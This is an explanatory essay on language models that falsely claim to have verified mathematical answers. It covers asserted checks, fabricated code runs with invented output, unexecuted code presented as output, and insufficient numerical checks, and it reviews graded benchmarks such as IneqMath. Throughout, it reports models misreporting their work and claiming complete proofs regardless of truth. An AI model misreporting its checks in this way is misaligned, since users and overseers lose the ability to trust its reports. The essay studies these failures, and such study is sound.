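# Language models that claim to have checked a mathematical answer when they have not

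## What counts as a check, and four ways a claim of one can fail

Many people now use large language models to solve mathematical problems. The solutions often include a claim that the model checked its work, such as "a numerical check confirms this" or "I ran this in Python". Some of these claims are true. In other cases the model did no calculation, or did one that could not support the conclusion it drew.

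Language models are no longer weak at mathematics, but whether they report their checking truthfully is a separate matter. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT models a random sample of 200 conjectures, which are statements proposed as true but not yet proved, from recent papers. The models offered counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55. Jenne and colleagues did not try to have experts verify all of these solutions. They had fresh copies of the models review them, and 84% passed. A reader with less time will be tempted to rely on a model's claim that it checked its own solution.

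A user of an online forum reported asking a model for the mean of five numbers and getting a wrong answer. When the user told it to recheck, the model replied that it had done so and that the answer was correct. The mistake surfaced only when the user asked to see the recomputation step by step. This is one person's summary of one conversation, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it raises the more basic question of what rechecking would have consisted of for a program that only writes text.

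### Calculating in writing and running a program

A model writes its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time, using all the text so far to compute what is likely to come next. It can do small sums as part of this computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time, added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly. Yet when someone asks the model how it reached the correct answer, 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1, which is not the method it used.

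Longer calculations need working space, which the model's own text provides. To multiply 47 by 86, a model can write 47 × 80 + 47 × 6, then 3,760 + 282, then 4,042, and each line becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. This working, written before the final answer, is called chain of thought, and companies often hide it from the user. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), from the Canadian AI research institute Amii, explains that chain of thought widens the range of what a model can compute. The model in the forum post could therefore have rechecked the mean without outside help, by adding the five numbers again in writing and dividing by five. That would have been a real check that anyone could have followed, though it might have gone wrong.

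The written working does not reliably show what the model did. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but their tracing found no evidence of one. The tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it could in principle have missed a calculation. A chain of thought can also show that the model did not do what it claims. Halstead and Westover told OpenAI's o3-mini to execute a piece of code exactly as written. They argue that on difficult requests like this one, the chain of thought often reveals intentional deception, in which the model claims to have done a task it could not do.

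A language model cannot run a program by itself. Running a program takes an interpreter, which is software that carries out instructions exactly, one after another, and a language model does not contain one. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes for developers how a model can use other software instead. The model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. Other software runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, where the model can use it. A real run therefore leaves a trace outside the model's prose. If the surrounding software keeps an execution log, which is a record of the model's calls and their results, anyone who has the log can compare it with the claim "I ran this in Python", but someone who has only the finished solution cannot.

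Whether a model can call an interpreter depends on the product it is used in. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied conversations from 2023 and 2024 between members of the public and a free chat service that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The service gave the models no tools, but in 2023 OpenAI had begun offering its paying subscribers a Python interpreter with GPT-4. The same model could therefore run code in one product but not in the other, and users could not easily tell whether theirs could. O'Brien and colleagues found 84 conversations in which a user asked the free service to run code or give the code's literal output. By their approximate count, the assistant said outright that it lacked some ability in only 36% of them.

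### What a computation can settle

Even if the computation really happened, how much it supports depends on the claim. Numerical evidence covers only the cases somebody tried, whereas a proof is an argument that covers every case under the claim, even when there are infinitely many.

The standard warning is the formula n² + n + 41, a version of which Leonhard Euler published in the eighteenth century. For n = 0, 1, and 2, it gives 41, 43, and 47, which are all prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide them. The formula gives primes for all forty values from n = 0 through n = 39. At n = 40, it gives 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41², or 1,681, which is not prime.

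The same forty values support the claim that n² + n + 41 is always odd just as well, but this claim also has a short proof. The expression n² + n equals n × (n + 1), and one of two neighbouring whole numbers is always even, so their product is even and adding 41 makes it odd. Nobody could tell from the table alone which of the two claims was true.

Computation can settle some questions outright. A single exception refutes a general claim, as n = 40 does here, and the exception can be far easier to check than it was to find. The Jacobian conjecture, which took its current form in 1939, is a recent example. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can undo the first if the first map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from its rates of change, is the same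 nonzero number everywhere. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables that came out of work by Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Cook (2026) explains in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that the determinant of Alpöge's map is −2 everywhere, yet the map can't be undone because it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the point (−1/4, 0, 0).

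Anyone can redo this by hand. The last coordinate of the map, as given in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At the first point every term is zero, and at the second the terms are 2, 9/2 and −13/2, which add up to zero. The other two coordinates take a few more lines. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs mechanically.

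Computer work has confirmed the two-variable version of the Jacobian conjecture for polynomials up to degree 100, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. That is far more than forty values of n, but it still does not cover degree 101.

Even a sound counterexample refutes only the statement as written. Some counterexamples in Jenne and colleagues' sample were objects such as a single-vertex graph, which the mathematicians behind the conjecture had probably meant to exclude.

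Computation can also check every case in a finite list. There are 2,048 possible selections from eleven given numbers, for example, and a program can settle which ones add up to 389 by trying them all. Sometimes a short argument reduces infinitely many cases to a finite list. The remainder of n² on division by 4 depends only on the remainder of n, so squaring 0, 1, 2 and 3 is enough to prove that every square number leaves remainder 0 or 1. Without that argument, the four calculations would show only that the claim holds for those four numbers.

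Finally, a computation can give the value of an expression, but only if the computation is exact. Decimal approximations can mislead. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is about 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about sixteen significant digits, so it cannot distinguish this number from a whole number.

### Four failures

The false claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n will serve to illustrate all of them.

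An *asserted check* is a statement in a solution that the model has verified something, without showing any computation or result. One example is "A numerical check confirms that the formula always gives a prime." The recheck of the mean is another. An asserted check can be true, since the model may have done the work in a hidden chain of thought, but readers can't tell from the solution.

A *fabricated execution* is a claim that code ran when none did, often with invented output. For example, a model might write, "I ran this in Python for n up to 1,000 and every value was prime," when a real run would soon have produced 1,681, which is not prime. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. On the free chat service that O'Brien and colleagues studied, one user asked to see the result of some code, and the assistant gave "the result of running the above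 code", though it had no way to run it.

A model that has a tool may still fabricate its results. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) compared the final answers of 13 models with records of their tool use on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks. Depending on the model, in between 0 and 42.5% of runs the model reported tool results when no call had gone through. Gurram attributes this largely to the software connecting the models to the tools, which accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same output, then ended the session without carrying out the request. The models were mostly older ones and the tasks were not mathematical, so the percentages will not carry over, but the same failure could just as easily occur with a Python interpreter.

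*Unexecuted code* is code that a model writes into its answer but does not run, predicting the output as text instead. For example, a solution might show a short loop over n from 0 to 100 and, beneath it, the line "Output: all prime". In a real case from the study by O'Brien and colleagues, a user gave the assistant eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The assistant wrote a sensible program to try the combinations, followed by an "Output" block with two answers, 30 + 105 + 248 + 6 and 248 + 101 + 26 + 14. Both add up to 389, but neither 6 nor 14 was among the user's numbers, so the program could not have printed either line.

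Such predictions are often right, particularly for the short exercises in programming textbooks, so a correct output is poor evidence that any code ran. The wording can also mislead. In another conversation, the assistant wrote that the output "would be" certain correlation coefficients and listed their values. Strictly, this was a prediction, but a user who wanted the statistics might easily have taken it for a result.

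An *insufficient check* is a computation that the model did run but that cannot support its conclusion. For example, the model uses a Python interpreter to find that the formula gives primes for n = 0 to 39, then writes that it gives a prime for every n. IneqMath, a 2025 benchmark of inequality problems, grades solutions for this kind of fault, among others.

### True reports and sound arguments

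With asserted checks, fabricated executions and unexecuted code, the report of the check may be false. With an insufficient check, the report is true but the argument does not hold. A solution can fail in one of these ways without failing in the other. Suppose a model with no interpreter writes, "I ran a script and found that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41²." The report is false because no script ran, but the refutation is valid, as anyone can confirm by multiplying 41 by 41. The model that sent forty values through a real interpreter gave a true report but no proof. The invented run up to n = 1,000 fails in both ways, because the code did not exist and a thousand primes would not have proved the claim even if it had printed them.

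A real tool call does not guarantee a true report either. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) forced models to make a call and arranged for every call to return something unusable. In 14.1% of responses, the model either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or cited an invented rule or limitation as a reason not to answer. There were no such responses when the tool returned an explicit error, but the share reached 45.3% when the tool signalled success and returned a corrupted, outdated or empty value. An execution log therefore has to include what the tool returned, because a record that a call took place would not reveal these fabrications.

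A correct final answer settles neither question. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for economic theory, reviews evidence that models get credit for right answers reached through invalid steps when graders look only at the answer. A report of a check can also be false when the answer is right. If the model in the forum post had got the mean right the first time, its statement that it had rechecked could still have been false, and the user would have had even less reason to ask for the steps.

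## How a claimed check takes the place of a proof step

To prove that 5 is the smallest value of some expression, a solver has to show that the expression can equal 5 and that it can never be less. One calculation is enough to show that it can equal 5, but showing that it is never less usually takes an argument. In many solutions, language models claim a check instead of giving that argument. The model finds a candidate answer by trying a few values or noticing a symmetry. It then names a method or mentions a check, says that this confirms the candidate, and draws a conclusion about all inputs. Because the candidate is often right, the missing argument is easy to overlook.

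The same thing happens with problems that require finding every solution of an equation. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding all functions f for which f(x² − y²) = x·f(x) − y·f(y). The model tests some simple forms, finds that f(x) = kx works, and offers that as its answer. Substituting kx proves that these functions are solutions, since both sides come to k(x² − y²). But the model gives no reason why there should be no others, which a full proof needs.

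Checking small cases sometimes settles only part of a problem. One problem in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad was to find every positive integer k for which the sum of the kth powers of the entries in row n of Pascal's triangle is divisible by n + 1 for every positive n. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so its sum is 2 + 2ᵏ, which is not a multiple of 3 when k is odd, and this rules out every odd k. Every even k works, but showing that takes a proof. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of the time on this olympiad and found that they often asserted, without proof, that a pattern in small cases would hold generally.

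Skipping a proof step can still lead to the right answer when a problem asks only for a number or formula. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had fourteen mathematicians read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, an early-2025 model, on hard problems of this kind. One described a case where the model arrived at a correct conjecture, made no attempt to prove it, and used it to get the right answer.

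Some of the missing work may be in the model's chain of thought. Mahdavi and colleagues read the chains of thought of DeepSeek and Gemini models and suggest that vague claims such as "It is easy to show that" often appear in the solution because the model has difficulty selecting which calculations to include.

### A minimum over triangles

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the IneqMath benchmark, includes an answer by OpenAI's o4-mini that shows in full how a claimed check takes the place of a proof step. The problem asks for the largest constant C such that a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 is at least C for every triangle with sides a, b and c, where a + b + c = 3. This amounts to finding the expression's minimum.

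The model first evaluates the expression for two triangles. The equilateral triangle with sides of 1 gives 13/3, or about 4.333. A triangle with sides of 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5, which is flattened into a line segment, gives 4.5. Based on this one flat triangle, the model writes that the expression is at least 4.5 for every flat triangle. It then writes that "a more detailed check" of the slice a = b = x, c = 3 − 2x gives a unique minimum of 13/3 at x = 1. It adds, "No other interior configuration yields a smaller value," and answers 13/3, which is correct.

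The solution doesn't include the detailed check, but anyone with some calculus can do it. On the slice, the expression becomes

F(x) = 2x² + (3 − 2x)² + (4/3)x²(3 − 2x) = 9 − 12x + 10x² − (8/3)x³,

and its rate of change is

F′(x) = −12 + 20x − 8x² = −4(2x − 3)(x − 1).

The sides form a triangle only when x is between 3/4 and 3/2. At x = 3/4 the two equal sides together are only as long as c, and at x = 3/2 c is 0. Between these values 2x − 3 is negative, so F′(x) has the same sign as x − 1. F therefore decreases until x = 1 and increases afterwards, so its minimum is F(1) = 13/3 and the model's statement about the slice is true.

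The slice contains only triangles with two equal sides, so it leaves out most triangles of perimeter 3. Specifying a triangle of perimeter 3 takes two numbers, and the slice is a single line through that two-dimensional region. For example, a 3-4-5 triangle scaled to perimeter 3 has sides 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so it is not on the slice. The expression equals 4.375 for that triangle, which is above 13/3, but that is only one more sample.

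For triangles with three different sides, the model relies entirely on the sentence beginning "No other interior configuration", which nothing in the solution supports. The expert who comments in the paper faults the model for not showing its work on the slice, but supplying that work, as above, still leaves the problem unproved.

What would prove it is a reason why triangles with two equal sides are the only ones that matter. Hold c fixed, so that a + b = 3 − c. Because a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab, the expression equals

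c² + (3 − c)² − (2 − 4c/3)ab.

Any side of a triangle is shorter than half the perimeter, so c is less than 3/2 and the bracket 2 − 4c/3 is positive. The expression is therefore smallest when ab is largest, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. So for every triangle, there is one with a = b and the same c for which the expression is no larger. This argument and the check on the slice together form a complete proof. The formula also confirms the model's guess about flat triangles, because when c = 3/2 the bracket is zero and the expression is 4.5 whatever a and b are.

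Other slices miss the maximum. Another problem in the paper asks for the maximum of x(x − y)(z − x) when x, y and z lie between 0 and 1. The solution sets y = z = 1 "without loss of generality", which turns the expression into −x(x − 1)², whose maximum is 0. But x = 2/3, y = 0 and z = 1 give 4/27. The solution still reaches the correct answer, 4/27, by taking the minimum on its slice, −4/27, and dropping the minus sign.

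A solution that shows all its steps can also be invalid. Sheng and colleagues gave o4-mini the triangle problem again, with a theorem about averages as a hint, and marked its new answer as correct. The model proves that a² + b² + c² is at least 3 and that abc is at most 1, then concludes that the whole expression is at least 3 + 4/3, or 13/3. This does not follow, because an upper limit on abc does not give a lower limit on the total. For the shrunken 3-4-5 triangle, 4abc/3 is 1.25, which is less than 4/3, and the total exceeds 13/3 only because the squares add up to 3.125. Sheng and colleagues give a valid proof elsewhere in the paper, using a different substitution.

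### Naming a method without applying it

In calculus problems, models often claim a check by naming a standard test. One IneqMath problem asks for the minimum of (a + 1/a)² + (b + 1/b)² for positive a and b with a + b = 1. o4-mini replaces b with 1 − a, notes that the resulting function is symmetric about a = 1/2, and finds the value 25/2 there. It then writes, "Checking the second derivative shows this is indeed a minimum," but doesn't give the second derivative.

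The second derivative measures how a curve bends. Here it is 4 + 6/a⁴ + 6/(1 − a)⁴, which equals 196 at a = 1/2. At a point where the curve is level, a positive second derivative shows only that the point is lower than its immediate neighbours. For example, the function t² − t⁴ is symmetric about 0 and passes the same test there, with a second derivative of 2. Its value at 0 is 0, but its value at t = 2 is −12.

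The formula for the second derivative shows much more than the test does. The second derivative is positive for every a between 0 and 1, so the curve bends upward throughout and can have only one low point, which proves the answer. When Sheng and colleagues had o4-mini criticise its own solution, the model wrote that symmetry doesn't exclude other level points and that it had never computed the second derivative. It then wrote out this proof.

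Looking for level points can also miss the edge of the domain. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) classifies proofs that work only in the middle under the error "boundary neglect". If the triangle problem had asked how large the expression can get, setting F′(x) to zero would not have helped, because the only level point inside the slice is the minimum, and F approaches its highest value, 4.5, at the two ends.

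A model can cite symmetry in place of a proof. o4-mini had to find the maximum of abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab for five positive numbers with a sum of 5. It stated that the maximum occurs when all five are equal, because rotating the letters leaves the expression unchanged. The answer, 5, is right, but this kind of symmetry doesn't guarantee that the maximum occurs at equal values. The expression ab + bc + cd + de + ea has the same symmetry and also equals 5 when all the numbers are 1, but it is larger when a and b are both 2.4 and the other three share the remaining 0.2, since ab alone is then 5.76.

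An appeal to common knowledge can assume the point in dispute. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-range model from 2025. One problem was to determine whether a certain random field from physics remains comparable, in a precise sense, after a shift. In one attempt, the model wrote that the field is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one and called this "a fundamental result". That claim is false in three dimensions. The rest of the proof followed correctly from the claim and reached the wrong answer.

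### A million terms of a divergent series

An infinite series converges if its running total approaches a finite number. A natural way to check is to add up many terms and see whether the total has stopped moving. The harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, diverges, but this check can make it look convergent. After a million terms the total is about 14.39, and every further term is smaller than 0.000001. A model that wrote "the partial sums stabilise near 14.39, which confirms convergence" would be describing a real computation accurately, to a few decimal places over the next few terms.

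Yet the series diverges, meaning that the total eventually passes any number. The terms after 1/2 can be grouped into blocks that double in length: 1/3 + 1/4, then 1/5 to 1/8, then 1/9 to 1/16, and so on. In each block, the smallest term times the number of terms is 1/2, so the block adds up to more than 1/2, and there are infinitely many blocks. The total grows very slowly, though, and takes about 272 million terms to reach 20.

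Running a longer program may make things worse. In single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, the total stops growing at about 15.40 after roughly two million terms, because each new term is then too small to change the stored number.

A sound calculation would also need a bound on the sum of the terms left out. For 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, where the nth term is 1/n², each term after the first is less than 1/(n − 1) − 1/n. When these differences are added, nearly everything cancels, so all the terms after the Nth add up to less than 1/N. Adding a million terms of this series therefore does determine the infinite sum to within 0.000001. *Nondegeneracy of the Sadovskii vortex* (2026), a computer-assisted proof, makes the same distinction, stating that its argument uses no convergence plot or empirical error estimate as an unproved hypothesis.

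### When samples amount to a proof

Samples of a function can prove something about the points between them, provided that something limits how far the function can move in the gaps. Suppose that f changes at a rate of at most L, so that moving a distance d changes it by at most Ld. Now sample f at spacing h across an interval, including both ends. Every point of the interval is within h/2 of a sample, so everywhere on it

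f ≥ (smallest sample) − Lh/2.

With L = 3, h = 0.01 and a smallest sample of 0.02, f is at least 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.005 on the whole interval, so it is positive there. If the smallest sample had been 0.01, the bound would have been −0.005, which would not have shown that f is positive. Halving the spacing would then have raised the bound to 0.0025, as long as none of the new samples was below 0.01.

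The value of L has to come from an argument about f, such as a bound on its derivative. Estimating L from the samples would be circular, because a function with a deep dip 0.001 wide can look smooth when sampled at a spacing of 0.01.

Sampling also falls short, by however little, when the function actually reaches the bound. On o4-mini's slice, F changes at a rate of at most 1.5. Evaluating it at spacing 0.001 takes 751 samples and proves that F is at least 13/3 − 0.00075. A finer grid makes the shortfall smaller but never zero. Algebra removes it, because

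F(x) − 13/3 = (2/3)(x − 1)²(7 − 4x),

which cannot be negative when x is below 7/4.

Interval arithmetic is the general method for proving a statement about a continuous range with finitely many computations. It replaces each number with an interval certain to contain it. For example, adding the interval from 1 to 2 to the interval from 3 to 5 gives the interval from 4 to 7, which contains every possible sum. A program divides the domain into pieces and evaluates the expression on each piece as a whole. If the resulting intervals all lie above zero and the pieces leave no gaps, the expression is positive throughout the domain. The program rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so an interval computed with limited precision may be wider but still contains every possible value.

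However, the intervals can be too wide to be useful. From x = 1.2 to x = 1.3, F stays between 4.39 and 4.45. Putting that interval into 9 − 12x + 10x² − (8/3)x³ term by term gives a range from about 1.94 to 6.89, because the arithmetic lets each x vary separately. The factored formula puts F − 13/3 between 0.048 and 0.132, which proves that F exceeds 13/3 there. *Decomposing Degree Assortativity in Sparse Spatial Networks* (2025) handles this problem similarly, with a program that combines the polynomials first, so that terms cancel exactly, and then inserts the intervals.

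A verifier also needs to be able to stop without a verdict. The one in *A Counterexample to the Exact Eight-Point Angular-Energy Conjecture* (2026) stops if it needs the sign of an interval that contains zero. Intervals also can't establish that two quantities are equal, because even a narrow interval contains many numbers, so *First Order Geometry of Equilateral Small Polygons* (2026) uses intervals for strict inequalities and exact algebra for equalities. Ordinary decimal arithmetic supplies only starting values.

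Researchers can search as loosely as they like if a separate, exact check certifies the result. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search in ordinary computer arithmetic for a better bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. The paper certifies the result by rounding the solution to exact fractions and replacing each logarithm with a fraction whose error could only weaken the bound. Others have since found better bounds, but the method of certifying this one is still valid.

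*Prime Labelings of Trees* (Ho, 2026) applies the approach on a far larger scale, with AI systems doing most of the work. The theorem is that the points of any tree, meaning a network without loops, can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on with no two linked points having numbers that share a factor greater than 1. For trees of intermediate size, the proof depends on many inequalities that must hold over whole ranges of sizes. Programs check these inequalities with exact fractions and accept a set of ranges only if it leaves no gaps. The programs have not been formally verified, so the proof still depends partly on trusting the code.

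### Evidence presented as evidence

Most mathematics starts with examples, and a solution can stop there if the writer says so. Experimental mathematicians compute to find patterns worth proving and publish them as conjectures. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports experiments with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, and stresses that the system was not proving theorems. Its results on finite tests suggested constructions, and the mathematicians still had to supply the general arguments.

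Ho's paper similarly lists the searches that found the parameters, the checks on which the theorem depends, and further tests, some on random inputs, that "the proof does not use". Those tests gave Ho more reason to trust the programs, and readers will not mistake them for steps in the proof.

By the same standard, o4-mini could have written that the minimum over triangles with two equal sides is 13/3, that it had found nothing lower elsewhere, and that it had no proof for the remaining triangles. That would have been a useful partial solution with no false claims. GPT-4.1's answer to another IneqMath problem partly meets this standard. GPT-4.1 compares two expressions at a = b = c = 1 and at a = 1, b = 4, c = 16, shows the results, and writes that the tests "strongly support" one direction of the inequality, which it then gives as its answer. The solution fails because the instructions asked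 for rigorous steps, but a reader can see the evidence behind the answer.

Human authors often write "a routine calculation shows", and a proof that spelled out every sum would be unreadable. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, allows for such omissions. When a solution says that one case follows by an argument similar to another's, the human annotators have to work out whether it does. An omission is harmless when the reader knows which calculation to do. The claim about o4-mini's slice meets this condition, since checking it takes a few lines of school calculus. The claim that "no other interior configuration yields a smaller value" does not meet it, because it restates the problem without indicating what to calculate.

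A model can hedge its conclusion and still misreport its checking. If it writes "the values I tried suggest 13/3" when it tried none, the conclusion is suitably cautious, but the claim to have tried values is false.

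## How often graded solutions rest on unsupported checks

A single solution can show how a claimed check replaces an argument, but estimating how often this happens requires a large set of solutions graded step by step. Several research groups published such sets in 2025, but none of the sets has an error category only for claimed checks. IneqMath, the inequality benchmark, comes closest because its grading instructions explicitly mention such claims.

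### How IneqMath grades a solution

Sheng and colleagues commissioned 200 new test problems from medallists at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, so that the problems were unlikely to be in the models' training data. In 96 of them, the model must find the best constant in an inequality, as in the triangle problem, and in the other 104 it must choose which sign, such as ≤ or ≥, belongs between two expressions. Both kinds have short answers that are easy to compare with the correct one. They asked 29 models for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps" and published the results in June 2025.

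Five LLM judges (language models instructed to grade another model's work) read each solution. One compares the final answer with the correct one, and the other four each look for one kind of fault. A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five.

The toy case judge looks for general conclusions drawn from particular values. In the paper's example, a solution evaluates (a/(b + c))² + b/(c + a) + (c/(a + b))², getting 1 when a = b = c and 2 when a = 0 and b = c = 1, and concludes that the expression is never less than 1. The conclusion is true, but two values do not prove it. The judge's instructions allow a solution to try values to explore the problem, to confirm that a bound can be reached, or to refute a claim.

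The instructions for the logical gap judge treat a claim such as "a numerical check shows" as valid only if it comes with "specific values, results, or graphs". They also tell the judge to fault a solution that names an optimisation method without applying it. In the accompanying example, a solution states, "A numerical check confirms that the minimum occurs when x = 1," and then gives 4 as the answer. The judge fails the solution because it shows no data from the check.

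The numerical approximation judge flags arithmetic on rounded values, such as replacing √5 with 2.236 and then adding 3. The numerical computation judge extracts the calculations from a solution and writes Python code to recompute them.

| Judge | Fault it looks for | Average failure rate | Agreement with human labels | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical gap | Missing steps and unsupported claims | 85.0% | 96% | 0.96 |
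| Toy case | General conclusions from particular values | 59.7% | 91% | 0.91 |
| Numerical approximation | Arithmetic on rounded values | 26.9% | 96% | 0.96 |
| Numerical computation | Wrong arithmetic | 6.8% | 71% | 0.80 |

### What the failure rates cover

The 24 models whose scores the paper lists gave the right final answer to 43.0% of the problems on average, and passed all five judges on 5.0%. OpenAI's o1 answered 125 problems correctly (62.5%), but only 16 of those answers (8.0% of all problems) came with a solution that passed. xAI's Grok 3 mini had the most right answers, at 71.5%, but passed all five judges on only 6.0% of the problems. OpenAI's o3 passed all five most often, on 21.0% of the problems, but still failed the logical gap judge on 60.5%.

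Many solutions failed more than one judge. The rates for logical gaps and toy cases add up to 144.7%, so at least 44.7% of solutions had both faults. One of the paper's examples of bad approximation is also a toy case. OpenAI's o3-mini had to compare a sum of three fractions with 1, for positive a, b and c that add up to 3. It found that the sum is exactly 1 when a, b and c are equal and about 2.774 when they are 2.5, 0.4 and 0.1. It concluded from these two points alone that the sum is always at least 1. Rounding wasn't the problem, because 2.774 is well above 1.

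These figures do not show how common asserted checks are, because the logical gap judge gives one verdict on a whole solution, and a solution can also fail for skipped algebra or an unjustified "without loss of generality". Even a count of asserted checks would not show how many were false, since the judge reads only the solution.

Requiring a solution to show values also has a weakness, because a model can supply wrong ones. Petrov and colleagues, who tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, print part of DeepSeek-R1's answer to the problem about powers of the entries in Pascal's triangle. For fourth powers, the model writes that testing rows up to n = 6 always gives an integer, which is true, but it shows no values. For row 7, it gives the sum as 1,894,391, finds that this is not divisible by 8, and rejects fourth powers. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is divisible by 8.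 The model's figure is odd, but the sum must be even because row 7 consists of four pairs of equal numbers. A grader who checked only whether the solution showed values would have accepted the false claim about row 7 and faulted the true one about the earlier rows.

Showing a real check doesn't help either if the model ignores the result. IneqMath includes a second version of the triangle problem, which asks whether a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 is at least 13/3. OpenAI's GPT-4o miscalculated (1/2)³ as 1/6 and arrived at a lower bound of 79/18. It then tested the equilateral triangle, correctly got 13/3, and wrote that equality holds there. But 13/3 is 78/18, which is less than the bound it had claimed to prove. In another problem, GPT-4o mini tried to refute an inequality with a single case, which is a valid method, but it got 5/16 for an expression that equals 9/16 and so rejected a true inequality.

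### The 10,000-token limit

Sheng and colleagues limited most models to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, which badly distorts the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right final answer to only 7.0% of the problems and scored 6.0% overall, yet it passed the toy case judge on 88.5% and the approximation judge on every problem. This is probably because most of its answers broke off early and so contained little that those judges could mark wrong. In another of the paper's experiments, the same model scored 43% overall on a sample of 40 test problems.

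Excluding Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash raises the average failure rate for toy cases from 59.7% to about 64% but barely changes the rate for logical gaps. A higher token limit did not help every model. o1's overall score was 8.0% with a limit of either 5,000 or 40,000 tokens, and o3's levelled off at around 31%.

### Errors in the judging

To test the judges, Sheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 80 solutions. The F1 scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The percentages imply that the logical gap judge disagreed with the human label on three solutions and the toy case judge on seven. The computation judge disagreed on almost three in ten.

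Agreement on new solutions is probably lower, because the researchers used the same development data to choose a model for each judge. The logical gap judge's accuracy ranged from 65% with GPT-4o mini to 96% with o4-mini.

The paper prints four misjudgements, and in each a judge passed a flawed solution. The toy case judge accepted a solution that set all three variables equal and then did careful calculus on the one that remained. The logical gap judge accepted a solution that set y = z = 1 "without loss of generality". The computation judge missed the claim that 0.4 + 0.0294 + 1.6 is 3.1294 (it is 2.0294) because it had selected only one sum to recompute, and it was a different one. If the computation judge usually errs by passing flawed solutions, the true rate of miscalculation is higher than 6.8%.

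The paper's own examples also contain mistakes. The solution it uses to illustrate the computation judge evaluates t + 27/t³ + 2/3 at t = 3 and gives 3 + 27/27 + 2/3 = 4, but the sum is 14/3. The script meant to verify this equation leaves out the 2/3 and so confirms the 4. The 2/3 may be a misprint in the solution, but as printed, the script is an insufficient check because it correctly computes a different sum from the one in the solution.

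Sheng and colleagues also mark some flawed solutions as correct. One is the answer to the triangle problem that uses abc ≤ 1 to support a lower bound. Another rests on the claim that, for all positive u, v and w,

(v + w)/√((u + v)(u + w)) < 2u/(2v + w) + 2u/(2w + v).

According to the solution, the difference between the two sides expands and simplifies to a fraction that is always positive, but the expansion is not shown. When u, v and w are all 1, the difference is 1/3 and the fraction is 1/18, so they are not equal. The inequality is also false, since at u = 0.1 and v = w = 1 the left side is about 1.82 and the right side is about 0.13.

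The algebraic check here is only asserted, yet the paper's expert commentary praises the solution for its algebraic manipulation. The paper marks a second attempt at the same problem as incorrect because it says only that a "more detailed" argument from a standard inequality settles the matter. Neither attempt contains a proof, but the one that passed includes a specific formula, which makes it look more like worked mathematics.

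The judges can also be stricter than a mathematician would be. The approximation judge failed a solution that added rounded values for a triangle, got about 114.7, and concluded that the total was more than 114. A careful solution would have bounded the rounding error, but the error was less than 0.1 and the conclusion was right, since the true total is about 114.63. Some of the drop from answer scores to overall scores therefore comes from strict rules about presentation.

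### What human graders found

Human grading avoids some of these problems, but it is slow and the samples are smaller. Petrov and colleagues gave 11 models four attempts at each of the olympiad's six problems, producing 264 solutions. Four graders with olympiad experience marked them, two per problem. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the models averaged 2.0 or less.

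The models nevertheless "almost always claimed to have solved the problems", according to Petrov and colleagues. The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at one problem, in which it reported that it could not produce a rigorous solution. Human contestants typically know when they have failed to solve a problem. A claim by these models that a proof was complete was almost worthless as evidence, because they made it whether or not it was true.

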